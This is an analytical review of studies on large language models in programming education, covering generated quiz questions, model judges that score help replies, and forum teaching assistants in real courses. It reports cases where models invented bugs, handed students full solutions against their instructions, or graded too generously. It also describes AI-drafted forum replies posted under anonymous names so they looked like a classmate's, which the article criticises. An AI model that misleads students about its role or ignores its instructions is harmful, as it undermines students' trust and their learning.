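Doughty and colleagues found most of the faults in questions for objectives about applying and creating, where students choose between pieces of code. This is probably because there are usually several ways to write a program. A quiz on writing functions would therefore be more likely to contain faults than these figures indicate, and a quiz on terminology would be less likely to.

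For questions like the one about `s`, software could run every option and flag any two that give the same result, but it could not check questions about concepts this way. In *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions*, An, Acharya and colleagues (2025) used Gemini and ChatGPT to write questions for data science courses. One question asked for the cost function used to train logistic regression, a standard method for sorting items into classes, and its options included both "log likelihood function" and "cross-entropy function". A student could defend either, since minimising cross-entropy amounts to maximising the log likelihood.

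Some questions that teachers present as good also have more than one correct answer. An and colleagues begin with a question an instructor might ask in class: which code calculates the mean of each column in a table of data, ignoring missing values? Both `data.mean()` and `data.mean(axis=0)` do so, because the pandas library works down the columns and skips missing values by default.

### How far to trust the comparison

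All thirteen raters, seven students and six instructors, were authors of the paper. Doughty and colleagues do not mention hiding each question's source from the raters. Every generated question had three options, so the raters could tell that a question with two or four options was written by a human. Authors who want their system to succeed may rate its output too generously. The finding about multiple correct answers went against the system, so it is more believable than the finding about objectives.

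The raters also disagreed about which questions were faulty. Their overall Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.22, although Gwet's AC1, another such measure, ranged from 0.62 to 0.96 across the six criteria. Both are calculated as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), but they estimate chance agreement differently.

Suppose two raters check 100 questions. They both pass 91, both fail 1 and disagree on the other 8, so they agree on 92%. Of their individual judgements, 95% are passes. Kappa calculates chance agreement as if each rater passed 95% of questions at random, which gives 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16. AC1 assumes that raters guess only on difficult cases, and puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. AC1 is then (0.92 − 0.095) / 0.905, or about 0.91.

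AC1 is high because the raters agreed that most questions were fine. Kappa is low because, of the nine questions that at least one rater failed, both failed only one. Doughty and colleagues are right that kappa looks poor whenever one answer dominates, and Moore and Diana (2026) also warn in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* that such measures depend on how common a fault is. But those nine questions matter to a teacher who wants to know how many questions are faulty.

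Raters' agreement varied by fault, with a kappa of 0.31 on whether a question had one correct answer and 0.07, barely above chance, on whether its options gave the answer away. The table's figures for the second fault, 4.0% and 0.9%, therefore depend heavily on who rated which question. Each question had fewer than three ratings on average, and the instructor's rating counted when a student and an instructor disagreed. Still, random disagreement would affect both groups of questions and would tend to hide a real difference between them rather than create one.

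The result on objectives has a more serious problem. GPT-4's prompt contained the objective, whereas two of the authors matched each human question afterwards to the closest objective in its module. A lecturer may have written a good question about something that no objective mentioned. The mix of courses probably made this worse. Two courses supplied 57% of the human questions but only 41 (17%) of the objectives, and the classifiers could not assign a level to 19 of those 41, many of which were poorly worded. However, the authors dropped 51 human questions that fitted no objective, which favoured the human questions. They acknowledge that their matching may explain part of the gap.

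The human questions may also set an unusually high standard for correctness because they came from published courses, where students have probably already reported the worst mistakes. In a busy teacher's first draft, over 1.1% of questions might well have more than one correct option.

### Questions about tracing code

In another 2023 comparison, *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Generating Code-Tracing Questions*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues studied questions that show a short program and ask the student to work out what it does. They collected 176 Java snippets, each with a human-written question, mostly from an online course for school students. GPT-4 wrote questions about the same snippets. Four computer science graduate students, all with at least a year of teaching or tutoring experience, then saw one question of each kind side by side, in random order and with the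 sources hidden.

On a five-point scale, the generated questions scored slightly lower than the human-written ones for relevance to learning objectives (4.62 against 4.78), clarity (4.42 against 4.72) and suitable difficulty (4.43 against 4.75). The difference in relevance to the code (4.64 against 4.72) was not significant. The median was 5 for both sets on all four criteria, so the gap came from a minority of weaker generated questions.

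This is consistent with the finding that GPT-4 matched objectives better, because here its prompt contained only the code and a description, not the course objectives. If anything, it supports the suspicion that GPT-4's earlier advantage came from having the objective in the prompt.

The raters judged 99 of the 176 generated questions to be human-written and 35 of the human-written questions to be GPT-4's. Fan and colleagues see this as a sign of quality, and also suggest that raters tended to attribute the better questions to people. Both may be true, but the raters answered "human" about two-thirds of the time, and that habit explains some of the generated questions they misjudged.

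The evidence is weaker than a sample of 176 pairs would normally provide. Each rater judged 44 snippets, so apparently only one person saw each pair, and agreement between raters cannot be measured. The reported test statistics are also far too small for 176 questions on each side. They would fit about 90, and Fan and colleagues do not explain the difference. Their comparison also provides little evidence about second correct options or distractors that give the answer away, because the generated questions they print have no answer options.

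They did notice that the questions lacked variety when the prompt included three samples. GPT-4 tended to copy the samples' form and ask for the output of the same method with different numbers. When they left the samples out, they got a wider range, including some questions that hardly involve tracing, such as what a function is for. Doughty and colleagues did include samples in their prompt, and left the variety of their questions for later work.

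### Newer models

An and colleagues, who worked with models available in spring 2025, report a much higher rejection rate than Doughty and colleagues. About two-thirds of the generated questions missed their standards, so they had to generate at least fifteen to get five good ones for each short stretch of a lecture. They list twelve kinds of fault. One question asked for the result of slicing a small table of numbers and offered no correct option. Another asked for the name of the engine mentioned in the section "What is Spark?".

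Their two-thirds figure is not comparable with the 18.3% that failed in 2023, because it is an instructor's estimate rather than a count against a rubric, and their list includes questions that were merely trivial. Choosing the best five of fifteen questions also means discarding ten, however good they are.

*CODE-GEN* (Duan, Nwanganga and Wang, 2026) reports a more systematic test. Its system retrieves a course's objectives, sample questions and code, and GPT-4.1 uses them to write a Python question. A second model, GPT-5-mini, runs the code where necessary and judges the question on seven criteria. Six people with long experience of teaching beginners then reviewed 288 questions and judged that the answer marked as correct was wrong in about 4% of them. The teachers and GPT-5-mini both approved the match with the course's concepts in 98.6% of questions, but both approved the distractors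 in only 79.9%.

Most of the weak distractors contained mistakes that no beginner would make. One teacher suggested `pop('Leprechaun')` and `remove(4)` as replacement distractors for a question about lists, because students confuse `pop`, which takes a position, with `remove`, which takes a value. GPT-5-mini was little help in identifying poor distractors. It approved them in 15.6% of all questions and must have missed at least three-quarters of them. It also made simpler mistakes, such as sometimes treating a correct answer of 2 as the second option.

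None of the seven criteria directly covers whether a second option is also right, so the question about reversing words could pass the check on its answer because A is valid. Duan and colleagues had no human-written questions for comparison, and each teacher saw the model's verdict before agreeing or disagreeing, which may have made agreement more likely. They chose GPT-4.1 over Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others for its balance of accuracy, novelty and speed, although it was not the most capable model they tried.

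Perich and Rajasekhar (2026) compared generated and human-written questions in *A Cross-Disciplinary Study Evaluating the Effectiveness of GenAI-Created Multiple Choice Questions*. They work for zyBooks, a textbook publisher, and tested its tool, which uses GPT-4.1-mini. In computer science, 87.8% of the generated questions were acceptable, compared with 83.9% of those written by the publisher's experts. Across computing, data science and mathematics, the human-written questions failed more often on clarity (5.3%, against 2.5% of the generated ones) but less often on accuracy.

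However, software scored the questions. SAQUET, a program that checks multiple-choice questions for 19 common flaws, counted a question as acceptable if it had no more than one flaw, so a question with two correct answers and no other flaw would pass. SAQUET is also poor at detecting that flaw. Moore and Diana report F1 scores for it of 0 to 0.46, depending on the subject. F1 combines the share of real flaws the program finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. SAQUET's overall accuracy was 94.13%, but flaws are so rare that a program that never reported any would have scored 93.09%.

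Some of the zyBooks sample questions still give away their answers. One asks what type of "dirty data" a missing value is, and the correct answer is "Missing data". Another asks which kind of imputation replaces missing values with the mean, and the correct answer is "Mean".

Other automatic checks also miss many faulty questions. Moore and Diana describe a 2026 clinical pharmacology study by Gérard and colleagues that flagged a question when two models agreed on an answer different from the key. This method found only 35.3% of the faulty questions, though it seldom flagged sound ones. Involving a teacher doesn't guarantee sound questions either. Moore and Diana also review a 2026 study by Menze and colleagues in which 19 teachers produced 152 questions, and the ones written with AI support had more flaws. But models did most of the flagging, and all the teachers did the tasks in the same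 order, so the AI support may not be the cause.

*A Human-AI Collaborative Assessment of AI-Generated vs. Human-Created MCQ Distractors* (Liu, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) examined only distractors. The study used 349 questions from a high-school programming course, each with three distractors written by teachers and three by GPT-4. Human experts and two AI models each picked the best three of the six, which were presented in random order without their source. The teachers' distractors did somewhat better on questions that required understanding, analysis or evaluation, but not significantly. In a statistics course, the teachers' distractors did significantly better on the same three kinds of question, with a large advantage on analysis questions.

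This method can't detect a distractor that is also a correct answer, and may even favour one, because the AI judges were instructed to prefer distractors that were plausible and similar to the correct answer. One of the judges, GPT-4o, was also closely related to the model that wrote the distractors.

Experts can only guess which wrong answers, or distractors, students will find tempting. Lee, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction*, trained a model to predict which of two distractors more students would choose, then used its rankings to train another model to write distractors. Experts can also misjudge whole questions. In *Looks good on paper*, a study not specific to computing, 109 university lecturers chose questions for a mock exam. Of the questions they chose, 45% were AI-generated, but the generated questions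 proved weaker when students sat the exam.

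## Generated answers to student questions scored against expert answers

A student's question can have many good answers, so to score a generated reply, researchers usually ask an expert what a good reply to that student would contain. In *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests*, Hellas, Koutcheme and colleagues (2023) did this for 150 requests from Aalto University's open online course in Dart.

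### Help requests in 2023

Students in the course could ask for help once their program had failed the automatic tests. The researchers picked ten requests from each of the fifteen exercises with the most requests. The course's teacher then listed every problem worth commenting on in each program, 275 in all. Codex and GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, received the exercise, the student's code and instructions to give suggestions but no solution or corrected code. The researchers left out the students' own messages, which rarely conveyed more than that the student was stuck.

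In a first sample of 30 requests, GPT-3.5 pointed out at least one real problem 90% of the time and Codex 70%. The 90% figure appears in the paper's abstract, but GPT-3.5 did less well on the full set of 150 requests. Of its replies to those, 82% mentioned at least one real problem, 55% mentioned every real problem, 48% reported a problem that did not exist, and 65% contained what amounted to a full solution.

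One student wanted to print a list in reverse order and started the loop at `list.length`, which is one past the last item. GPT-3.5 correctly explained this error, but then advised the student to remove an extra closing brace that wasn't there. A student who followed both pieces of advice would have swapped one error for another. Nearly all the replies had a confident tone, including those that were completely wrong.

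How often GPT-3.5 invented a problem depended heavily on the exercise. It invented one in nine of ten replies about subtracting one number from another, but in only one of ten about printing a first and last name. A different choice of exercises could therefore have changed the 48% figure substantially. Hellas and colleagues thought fewer than ten of the 150 replies were good enough to send without editing, mainly because so many gave away the solution.

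Newer models have replaced GPT-3.5, but at first they still wrote code for students. *Improving AI in CS50* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly ten million replies from the chatbot of Harvard's introductory computer science course. Its instructions ruled out direct code solutions, yet 22% of the replies contained a block of code. The share rose from 20% to 25% when the course moved from GPT-4 to the newer GPT-4o. A code block may be a harmless two-line example, so these figures overstate how often the chatbot gave solutions.

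### A reference answer and a model judge

Van Mullem and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison between newer models and teachers. They sampled 200 of the 1,140 questions that students in the Python course asked on Dodona, the platform where they submit exercises. They dropped 30 questions that raised privacy concerns or were unusable, for example because they lacked context. One expert from the course staff wrote a reference answer to each of the remaining 170. If a question concerned the student's own code, the expert tried out the suggested fix first.

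Older measures of text similarity count shared words, so they work badly on answers like "Assign the result to a variable" and "You are throwing the converted value away", which make the same point in different words. Van Mullem and colleagues therefore used an LLM-as-a-judge, a language model that scores answers by a written rubric. Researchers had already tried this on feedback for beginners. *Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge other models' comments on faulty Dart programs, and *Evaluating Language Models for Generating and Judging Programming Feedback* (2024) had experts grade 456 pieces of feedback and tested models as judges.

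The judge's prompt contains the reference answer, the answer to be scored and the rubric. The judge lists the core points of the reference answer, notes which of them are missing from the other answer and what that answer adds, writes a short justification, and gives a score from 0 to 5. In shortened form, the rubric is:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Gives everything in the reference answer, or an equivalent solution |
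| 4 | Covers all the core points, with a detail added or missing |
| 3 | Has the main ideas, but adds a few details or misses one important point |
| 2 | Overlaps in part, but is too wordy, raises unrelated problems or misses several points |
| 1 | Misses most of the points, misleads, or contains incorrect information |
| 0 | Contains none of the reference answer's points |

A score of 3 or more means that the answer is acceptable to show to a student.

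Van Mullem and colleagues illustrate the scoring with the student who called `math.radians(x1)` without storing the result. The reference answer has two core points. The student must assign the returned value to a variable, and without the assignment the program loses the converted value. One generated answer covered both points and gave the correct line of code. It also included advice to round the final distance instead of truncating it. The judge listed this advice as an extra point unrelated to the radians and scored the answer 4. The expert also scored it 4 and mentioned the same addition.

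But the rounding advice was correct, and the student needed it. The assignment asks for the distance to the nearest whole kilometre, while the student's program prints `int(d)`, which cuts off the decimals. Once the angles are in radians, the assignment's sample input gives 8,947.93 km, so the program prints 8947 when the test requires 8948. A student who followed the reference answer, or the reply that staff sent, would still fail that test. The generated answer lost a point for mentioning this second bug, which the expert had left out. Hellas and colleagues, who checked whether a reply mentioned every real problem, would have rated the generated answer above the reference.

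### Do the models beat the staff?

Van Mullem and colleagues used the judge to score the replies that staff had sent during the course, and these averaged 2.925. Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, averaged 3.335. In a run with minimal reasoning, 82.35% of its answers scored 3 or more, compared with 64.93% of the staff's. Every recent model tested from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic except GPT-5 mini outscored the staff. Gemma-27B, a 2024 model that a university can run on its own computers, scored 1.82.

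Gemini 3 Flash cost about half a cent per question, so answering all 1,140 questions from the semester would have cost $5.67. The most expensive model cost about 4.2 cents per question, which is still very little compared with the cost of a teacher's time to check a draft.

Van Mullem and colleagues conclude that LLMs outperform human educators at this task. That conclusion depends first on how reliably the judge scores answers. They compared its scores with an expert's on 100 other answers, and the two matched exactly in 55% of cases and came within one point in about 92%. Weighted kappa, a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.655. These figures may overstate the judge's agreement with the expert, because they had repeatedly adjusted its prompt to improve agreement on the same 100 answers.

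The judge is off by a point or more in 45% of cases, but it could still detect a difference of 0.41 because random errors mostly cancel out over more than a hundred answers. A consistent bias towards one kind of answer would be more serious, and the 100 answers can't rule it out because models wrote all of them. Half came from a prompt that set no limit on length and half from one that asked for short answers. Nobody checked how well the judge scores short, hurried replies from teachers.

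The comparison also uses different sets of questions, because staff had answered only 134 of the 170. Students had solved the other problems themselves or no longer needed help. This difference can't explain the whole gap in acceptable answers. Gemini 3 Flash scored 3 or more on 140 questions. Even if those included all 36 that staff left unanswered, it would have scored 3 or more on 104 of the other 134, or 77.6%, compared with 64.93% for staff. For the 36 unanswered questions to explain the gap in average scores, Gemini 3 Flash would have needed to average about 4.9 on them, which is very unlikely.

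The conditions for staff and models differed more than the questions did. Staff were answering real students under time pressure, and they could keep a reply short because the student could write back. They could also attach it to a particular line of code. The reply about radians begins "These statements have no effect", and on Dodona it appeared directly below those statements, but the judge received only the text. The models used a prompt that Van Mullem and colleagues had refined by trial and error on the same course questions, using the judge's scores against reference answers that the staff had never seen. By the rubric's standard, more than a third of the staff's replies were unfit to show to students. Some probably were poor, but it seems likelier that many were just shorter than the expert's.

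The rubric also handles mistakes badly. It reserves a score of 1 for answers that mislead or contain incorrect information, but the judge isn't given the student's question, code or assignment. The judge could recognise a false statement about Python in general, but couldn't tell a real second bug, such as the missing rounding, from an imaginary one, such as GPT-3.5's extra brace. The judge could treat either as an added detail and deduct one point, leaving the answer with a 4.

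The rubric also has no rule about giving away the solution. An answer that prints the whole corrected program may cover every teaching point. The judge might take off a point or two for the extra material, but would take off the same for an answer that explained too much in plain words. Hellas and colleagues avoided this by recording invented problems and given-away solutions separately.

The results are good evidence that a cheap model can cover an expert's main points at least as often as busy staff do. They are much weaker evidence that the model's answers are more accurate, and they don't show that students learn more from those answers. The scores may also understate what the best models can do, since a model loses points for spotting more bugs than the expert did. Van Mullem and colleagues found that gains shrank among the strongest models, which they attribute partly to the difficulty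 of getting a perfect score on open-ended questions.

### How reliable other model judges are

Language models judge answers best when the answers are plainly right or wrong. *QuArch* (2025), a set of test questions on computer architecture, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge. The model agreed with the experts' consensus on 89.4% of answers, while two experts agreed with each other on 90.9%.

*EduMod-LLM* (Mittal, Khare and colleagues, 2026) used forum questions from a data science course of about 1,200 students at the University of California, Berkeley. Two teaching assistants helped to write a rubric for factual accuracy, relevance and style, and scored 180 answers. DeepSeek-V3, the language model that best matched their scores, gave exactly the same score more than 70% of the time on all three criteria, and close to 90% of the time on factual accuracy. But most answers scored near the maximum,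 with averages of about 4.5 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.9 for relevance, so a model that gave every answer full marks would also have matched the assistants often.

Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4 matched their staff's preferences between two chatbot replies in 82% of 50 cases. The standard was lenient, because GPT-4 had to agree with only one of three choices: the developers' choice, the most popular choice among all staff, or the most popular choice among experienced staff.

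Some language models are too generous when they grade answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot for questions about university policy, GPT-5.4 gave the answers an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while human raters gave them 1.24. Agreement between the model and the human raters was low, with a kappa of 0.144. A model that inflates all scores equally can still rank answers correctly, but it can make a weak chatbot look ready for students.

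A judge that does well on average can also fail on some kinds of question. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared OpenAI's o3-mini with two teaching assistants at grading proofs. On one part of the assignment, o3-mini agreed with the graduate assistant every time. On another, it agreed with each assistant only 33% of the time, although the assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time.

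That comparison is informative because it includes how often people agree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) argues that a judge's agreement needs this kind of human baseline, measured separately for the items that people dispute. Van Mullem and colleagues report no baseline for their judge. The judge would be about as good as a person if two experts also gave the same score only 55% of the time, but much worse if they agreed 85% of the time.

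### Why a teacher still checks the drafts

Despite the scores, Van Mullem and colleagues don't recommend sending generated answers straight to students, because some are inaccurate or too detailed, or give away the solution. Thirty of Gemini 3 Flash's 170 answers fell below 3, the rubric's threshold for showing an answer to a student. At that rate, about 200 of the semester's 1,140 questions would have received an answer below the threshold.

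Dodona now drafts replies with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a teacher reviews and edits each one before the student receives it. Van Mullem and colleagues have not yet studied whether this makes the answers more accurate. Miroyan and Mitra (2025) found in *Analyzing Pedagogical Quality and Efficiency of LLM Responses with TA Feedback* that most edits by teaching assistants were deletions made to improve the teaching style, so checking a draft may mostly involve cutting text.

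An earlier study of first drafts offers little evidence either way. *BoilerTAI* (Sinha, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 drafts to one teaching assistant in each of four programming courses at Purdue University for three and a half months. Each course had about 200 students, who did not know about the trial. At the end, all four assistants somewhat agreed that the quality of their replies had improved, and three somewhat agreed that they had become more efficient. Three reported correcting or substantially changing the drafts about half the time or more.

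The reported gains are entirely these four people's impressions. The paper gives no response times from before the trial and no scores for the answers. Its abstract reports no significant difference in how students received AI-assisted and ordinary replies, but the researchers deliberately did not survey the students. Three of the assistants simply thought students had reacted well.

### What retrieval and fine-tuning add

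Van Mullem and colleagues gave the models context for each question, including the assignment, the failed tests and warnings about coding style, but no lecture notes or past answers. *RetLLM-E* (Mitra, Miroyan and colleagues, 2024) used retrieval to give a model course materials and instructors' answers to earlier questions, and tested this on real forum questions. Retrieval combined with a carefully designed prompt produced better answers than either retrieval alone or a model with no course information.

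Finding better documents does not guarantee better answers. Ordinary retrieval cuts an assignment into chunks of fixed length, which can separate a question from its solution. Mittal and colleagues split assignments where each question begins, and had a model summarise the pieces into a tree, with broad summaries at the top and the original text at the bottom. To find a document, a model starts at the top and moves down. On 111 questions about assignments, the first result's recall (the share of relevant documents found) was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for a standard search by embeddings.

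With GPT-4o writing the answers, the new system scored 4.53 out of 5 for factual accuracy on 1,000 forum questions, nearly the same as the 4.55 for Berkeley's existing assistant, which used the same model and an older search. Switching to GPT-4.1 raised the new system's score to 4.65. Mittal and colleagues conclude that retrieval was the most important part of their design, but these scores don't support that. The two systems also differed in how they chose which sources to search, so the comparison doesn't isolate retrieval. The effect may have been small because many of the questions were not about assignments, GPT-4o may not have needed the document to answer some of the others, and scores this close to 5 leave little room for improvement.

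An answer can also be faithful to its sources and still be wrong. Human raters in *Unjamming Deferrals* scored the policy chatbot's answers separately for groundedness (support from the retrieved text) and correctness. The answers averaged 1.63 out of 2 for groundedness and 1.24 for correctness. Something similar could easily happen on a course forum. If the search returns last year's late-submission policy, the model can report it accurately and give the student the wrong deadline.

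Retrieval may help smaller models more. *Small Language Models for Curriculum Based Guidance* tested eight open models with retrieval and found that, with good prompts, they could match GPT-4o in giving guidance based on course material. This result contrasts sharply with Gemma-27B's 1.82 on Dodona, but the tasks differ. Explaining course material mostly requires having the right passage, while finding a bug requires working out what the student's program does, which lecture notes may not help much with.

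Fine-tuning is another way to adapt a model. It continues the model's training on examples of the answers it should give. Wang and Singh combined it with retrieval in a system intended for course forums, but they tested the system only on HotpotQA, a public set of questions about Wikipedia articles. They used a small model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, and measured F1 on a scale up to 100:

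| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.0 | 26.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 59.6 | 62.2 |

Fine-tuning appears to help far more than retrieval, but the measure may exaggerate its effect. F1 on HotpotQA normally compares the words of an answer with those of a very short reference. For a question about a musician's former band, the reference is "Malfunkshun". The reply "His former band was Malfunkshun" is correct, but only one of its five words matches, so its precision is 1/5, its recall is 1, and its F1 is about 33 out of 100. A model can therefore gain a lot by learning to answer in one or two words, even though that would be a poor way to reply to a confused student.

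Wang and Singh also tried having one model write several separate chains of thought from the retrieved documents and a second model read them all before giving the final answer. If one chain is wrong, the others may correct it. The F1 score was 30.7 with one chain, 32.0 with two and 27.5 with four. With 390 test questions, differences this small may be partly due to chance. These runs used the original model, and Wang and Singh report no score for combining fine-tuning, retrieval and several chains.

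Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 50 carefully written exchanges in which a tutor declined to write code and guided the student towards the bug. Course staff at Harvard and Yale then chatted with pairs of versions and chose the better tutor. They preferred the fine-tuned version to the original about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. A version with just four example exchanges in its prompt did almost as well. Nobody scored the conversations for factual errors.

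## Forum assistants observed in running courses

Scoring answers to stored questions, as the Dodona benchmark did, does not show how a tool is used in a real course. Staff may have no time to check its drafts, and many students may never use it. Georgia Tech began studying forum assistants in running courses well before ChatGPT was released.

### Jill Watson

Hundreds of students took Georgia Tech's online course on knowledge-based AI when it first ran in autumn 2014, and their thousands of forum messages overwhelmed the staff. According to *AI-Powered Learning* (2020), this led researchers to build Jill Watson, a program that began answering routine questions on the forum in 2016. It ran on IBM's Watson platform and drew on a library of old questions and the replies human teaching assistants had written. In *The Return of Jill Watson* (2024), Goel, the project's co-director, writes that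 this version was biased because the library reflected the demographics of earlier classes.

From autumn 2023, Jill Watson ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its answers must draw only on passages retrieved from the syllabus and textbook, and it checks that the passages support each answer before sending it. Maiti and Goel (2024), in *How Do Students Interact with an LLM-powered Virtual Teaching Assistant*, describe it as a private assistant on the course website, so classmates no longer see its replies. Students in the knowledge-based AI course asked it an average of 2,173 questions a semester, up from about 85 for the version it replaced. Some of the increase may have come from adding the textbook, since the older version covered only the syllabus.

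Goel reports that Jill Watson's accuracy in tests before deployment ranged from about 75% to 97%. It correctly answered 75% to 80% of questions about syllabuses and usually more than 90% of questions about textbooks. Maiti and Goel explain that another model, Google's PaLM, not students, wrote the test questions and expected answers from the course documents. Every question therefore had an answer in the material, whereas students also ask about things that no document covers.

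In another test on generated questions, a human evaluator passed 78.7% of Jill Watson's answers and 30.7% of those from OpenAI's Assistant, a service for building such tools. This comparison did not take place in a classroom, although the headline of a Georgia Tech article about Jill Watson outperforming ChatGPT includes the words "in Real Classrooms".

In autumn 2023, the Jill Watson researchers randomly divided an online AI class of more than 600 students into sections with and without the assistant. Everyone could use ChatGPT. About 66% of students with access to Jill Watson got an A, compared with 62% of those without, and about 3% got a C, compared with 7%. Goel calls this a correlation and advises caution. Random assignment would normally support a stronger claim, but he gives no significance test for the grades. If each group had 300 students, chance alone would produce a gap of four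 points or more in A grades about three times in ten. It would produce the gap in C grades only about one time in forty, but comparing several grades makes it more likely that at least one will show a gap like that by chance.

Low usage is another reason for doubt. In spring 2024, 34% of the 223 students in the knowledge-based AI course used Jill Watson at least once. If use was similar in the experiment, a four-point rise across a whole section would require a rise of about twelve points among the students who used it.

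### Drafts that staff review first

Qiao and colleagues tried AIDA, their tool for drafting forum replies, during the first six weeks of a second-year Java course at Auckland. The course had 307 students, of whom 105 wrote 277 posts. Students could withdraw from the study by deleting their posts, and 253 posts remained. The instructor used AIDA to answer 95 of these.

More than half of the 95 replies needed fewer than ten additions and removals in total, and some needed none. Most edits were removals. For example, when a student wanted to clarify one detail of an assignment, GPT-4 produced a long draft with a code example, and the instructor cut the code.

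Even a small edit can matter. One student had tried to upload work to GitHub with `git push` and got an error because Git had no destination for the files. GPT-4's draft ended with a list of commands that included `git push origin main`, which the instructor changed to `git push -u origin main`. Both commands upload the files, but `-u` also makes Git remember the destination. Without it, the student would probably have got a similar error the next time they ran `git push`.

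The edit counts are a poor measure of how good GPT-4's drafts were. They leave out every draft the instructor threw away, and when the instructor requested a draft without giving any guidance, they usually deleted it and tried again with more specific instructions. Some heavy edits also had nothing to do with quality, because the instructor sometimes requested a draft only to open a reply box, then replaced the whole text with a sentence of their own.

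The instructor said in an interview that the main reason for large edits was that AIDA's answers were wrong, unclear or long-winded. If another attempt was no better, the instructor deleted most of the text and wrote the reply by hand, though this was uncommon. AIDA was most useful when the answer was somewhere in a handout and the instructor couldn't remember where. Brief answers were sometimes quicker to type directly. Choosing the right documents from AIDA's lists was also slow and sometimes led to trivial errors. Qiao and colleagues did not time any of this, so the evidence that AIDA reduced the workload is one instructor's impression.

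The instructor also used AIDA instead of a web search for questions they could not answer themselves. Review offers much less protection in these cases, because an instructor who doesn't know the answer may not recognise a wrong one.

*A Step Towards Adaptive Online Learning*, by Liu, Pankiewicz and colleagues, describes a less selective assistant, JeepyTA, which used GPT-3.5 to draft a reply to every student post in a graduate course on educational data mining in autumn 2023. Staff approved or rejected each draft, and could edit it first. Most of JeepyTA's 1,029 drafts responded to greetings, thank-you messages, submitted assignments and other posts that needed no reply. Only 89 responded to questions, and staff approved 22 of those.

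The 25% approval rate does not measure accuracy, because staff also rejected correct drafts. Some were so wordy that writing a new reply was faster than cutting the draft down. Others did not seem to have the emphasis the instructor wanted. JeepyTA also couldn't open links or images. The paper does not report how many of the 67 rejected drafts contained a false statement.

The course's subject provides an example of a correct answer that doesn't fit the course. Students build models that predict how learners will behave, and the course teaches them to test each model on learners whose data wasn't used to train it. ChatGPT is likely to suggest splitting the records at random, which is a legitimate method but can put the same learner's data in both the training set and the test set. The model then scores better than it would on new learners.

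The median response time fell from 7.09 hours the year before to 2.23 hours, or to 4.14 hours for the replies that staff wrote themselves. The researchers attribute the improvement to JeepyTA with "reasonable confidence". However, the course had also changed forum software and had a different group of students. Staff also received emails about JeepyTA's drafts, which may have brought them to the forum sooner regardless of the drafts' quality. The share of staff posts written at weekends rose from 10% to 29%. The researchers count this as help with inconvenient hours, but it may also mean more weekend work for teaching assistants.

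JeepyTA's staff had to handle about 47 drafts for each one they approved as an answer to a question. The Auckland instructor avoided most of that work by requesting a draft only when one seemed likely to help. Later versions of JeepyTA let staff switch off replies in parts of the forum, such as announcements.

### Replies that look like a classmate's

AIDA could post a reply under the instructor's name or anonymously. Anonymous replies looked like posts from another student. The instructor chose anonymity for about three-quarters of the drafts they requested. Students knew that the forum included an AI tool, but not which posts came from it. The university's ethics committee had approved this arrangement.

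Qiao and colleagues hoped that students would explore ideas more freely with someone who seemed to be a peer. They also wanted to avoid the common complaint that bots lack human intelligence and emotion. In the Git example, the instructor posted anonymously, hoping that seeing one student help another would encourage others to do the same. This makes some sense, since students may be more willing to question a classmate's answer than a lecturer's.

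The disguise worked, in that students replied to AIDA as if it were a classmate and asked it follow-up questions, but this made more work for the instructor. The forum software gives each anonymous author an animal name, such as "Anonymous Goose", for the whole thread. To answer a follow-up, the instructor had to post under the same name, which explains many of the drafts they requested and then overwrote.

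The main objection is that anonymity hides from students that a model drafted the answer and the instructor checked it, which would help them decide how far to trust it. A student may ignore good advice because it seems to come from someone equally confused. If the goal is for students to help each other, invented classmates make it look as if they already do, and leave real students fewer questions to answer. Students who found out might also start to doubt anonymous posts from real classmates.

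Qiao and colleagues did not compare anonymous replies with signed ones or measure whether students helped each other more, so the hoped-for benefits are untested. Signing a reply did not disclose the use of AI either, because signed replies carried only the instructor's name. The Purdue trial of GPT-4 drafts was even less open, as students there did not know it was taking place. A label such as "drafted by AI, checked by the instructor" would show students both the AI's role and the instructor's, though it might bring back the reluctance that the disguise was meant to avoid.

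### Answers that go straight to students

Review takes time, and students often need help when staff are busy or asleep. *Disdoc* (Doney, 2025) describes a computer systems course at Virginia Tech where 111 students were in the queue for office hours on the day a major project was due. Three teaching assistants spending 15 minutes on each student would have needed more than nine hours to clear the queue. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that use of an LLM-powered course assistant at the Colorado School of Mines stayed high from 6 pm to 1 am.

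Disdoc is a bot on Discord, a chat platform that the Virginia Tech course already used. It ran on GPT-3.5 for two weeks in spring 2024. Of the course's 340 students, 227 took part and asked 1,099 questions. The whole class could see Disdoc's answers, so it is the closest of these tools to a forum assistant. The Mines assistant, based on GPT-4, was private and had 589 users in three courses that same spring. *A Custom Generative AI Chatbot as a Course Resource* (Ai, Baveja and colleagues, 2024) describes a third tool, a GPT-4 chatbot at the University of Michigan. It helped with one difficult project in a web systems course of 703 students in autumn 2023, and could retrieve the project's specification, lecture slides and three semesters of forum threads.

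All three used retrieval, but the researchers judged the answers in different ways.

| Course | Who judged | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (Ai and colleagues) | Course instructors | 263 exchanges, from those students had submitted | 8.0% incorrect, 15.2% unhelpful |
| Mines (Liu, Hoang and colleagues) | Annotators whom the paper does not identify | 200 randomly chosen conversations from each of three courses | 2.17% erroneous, another 5.5% irrelevant or unhelpful |
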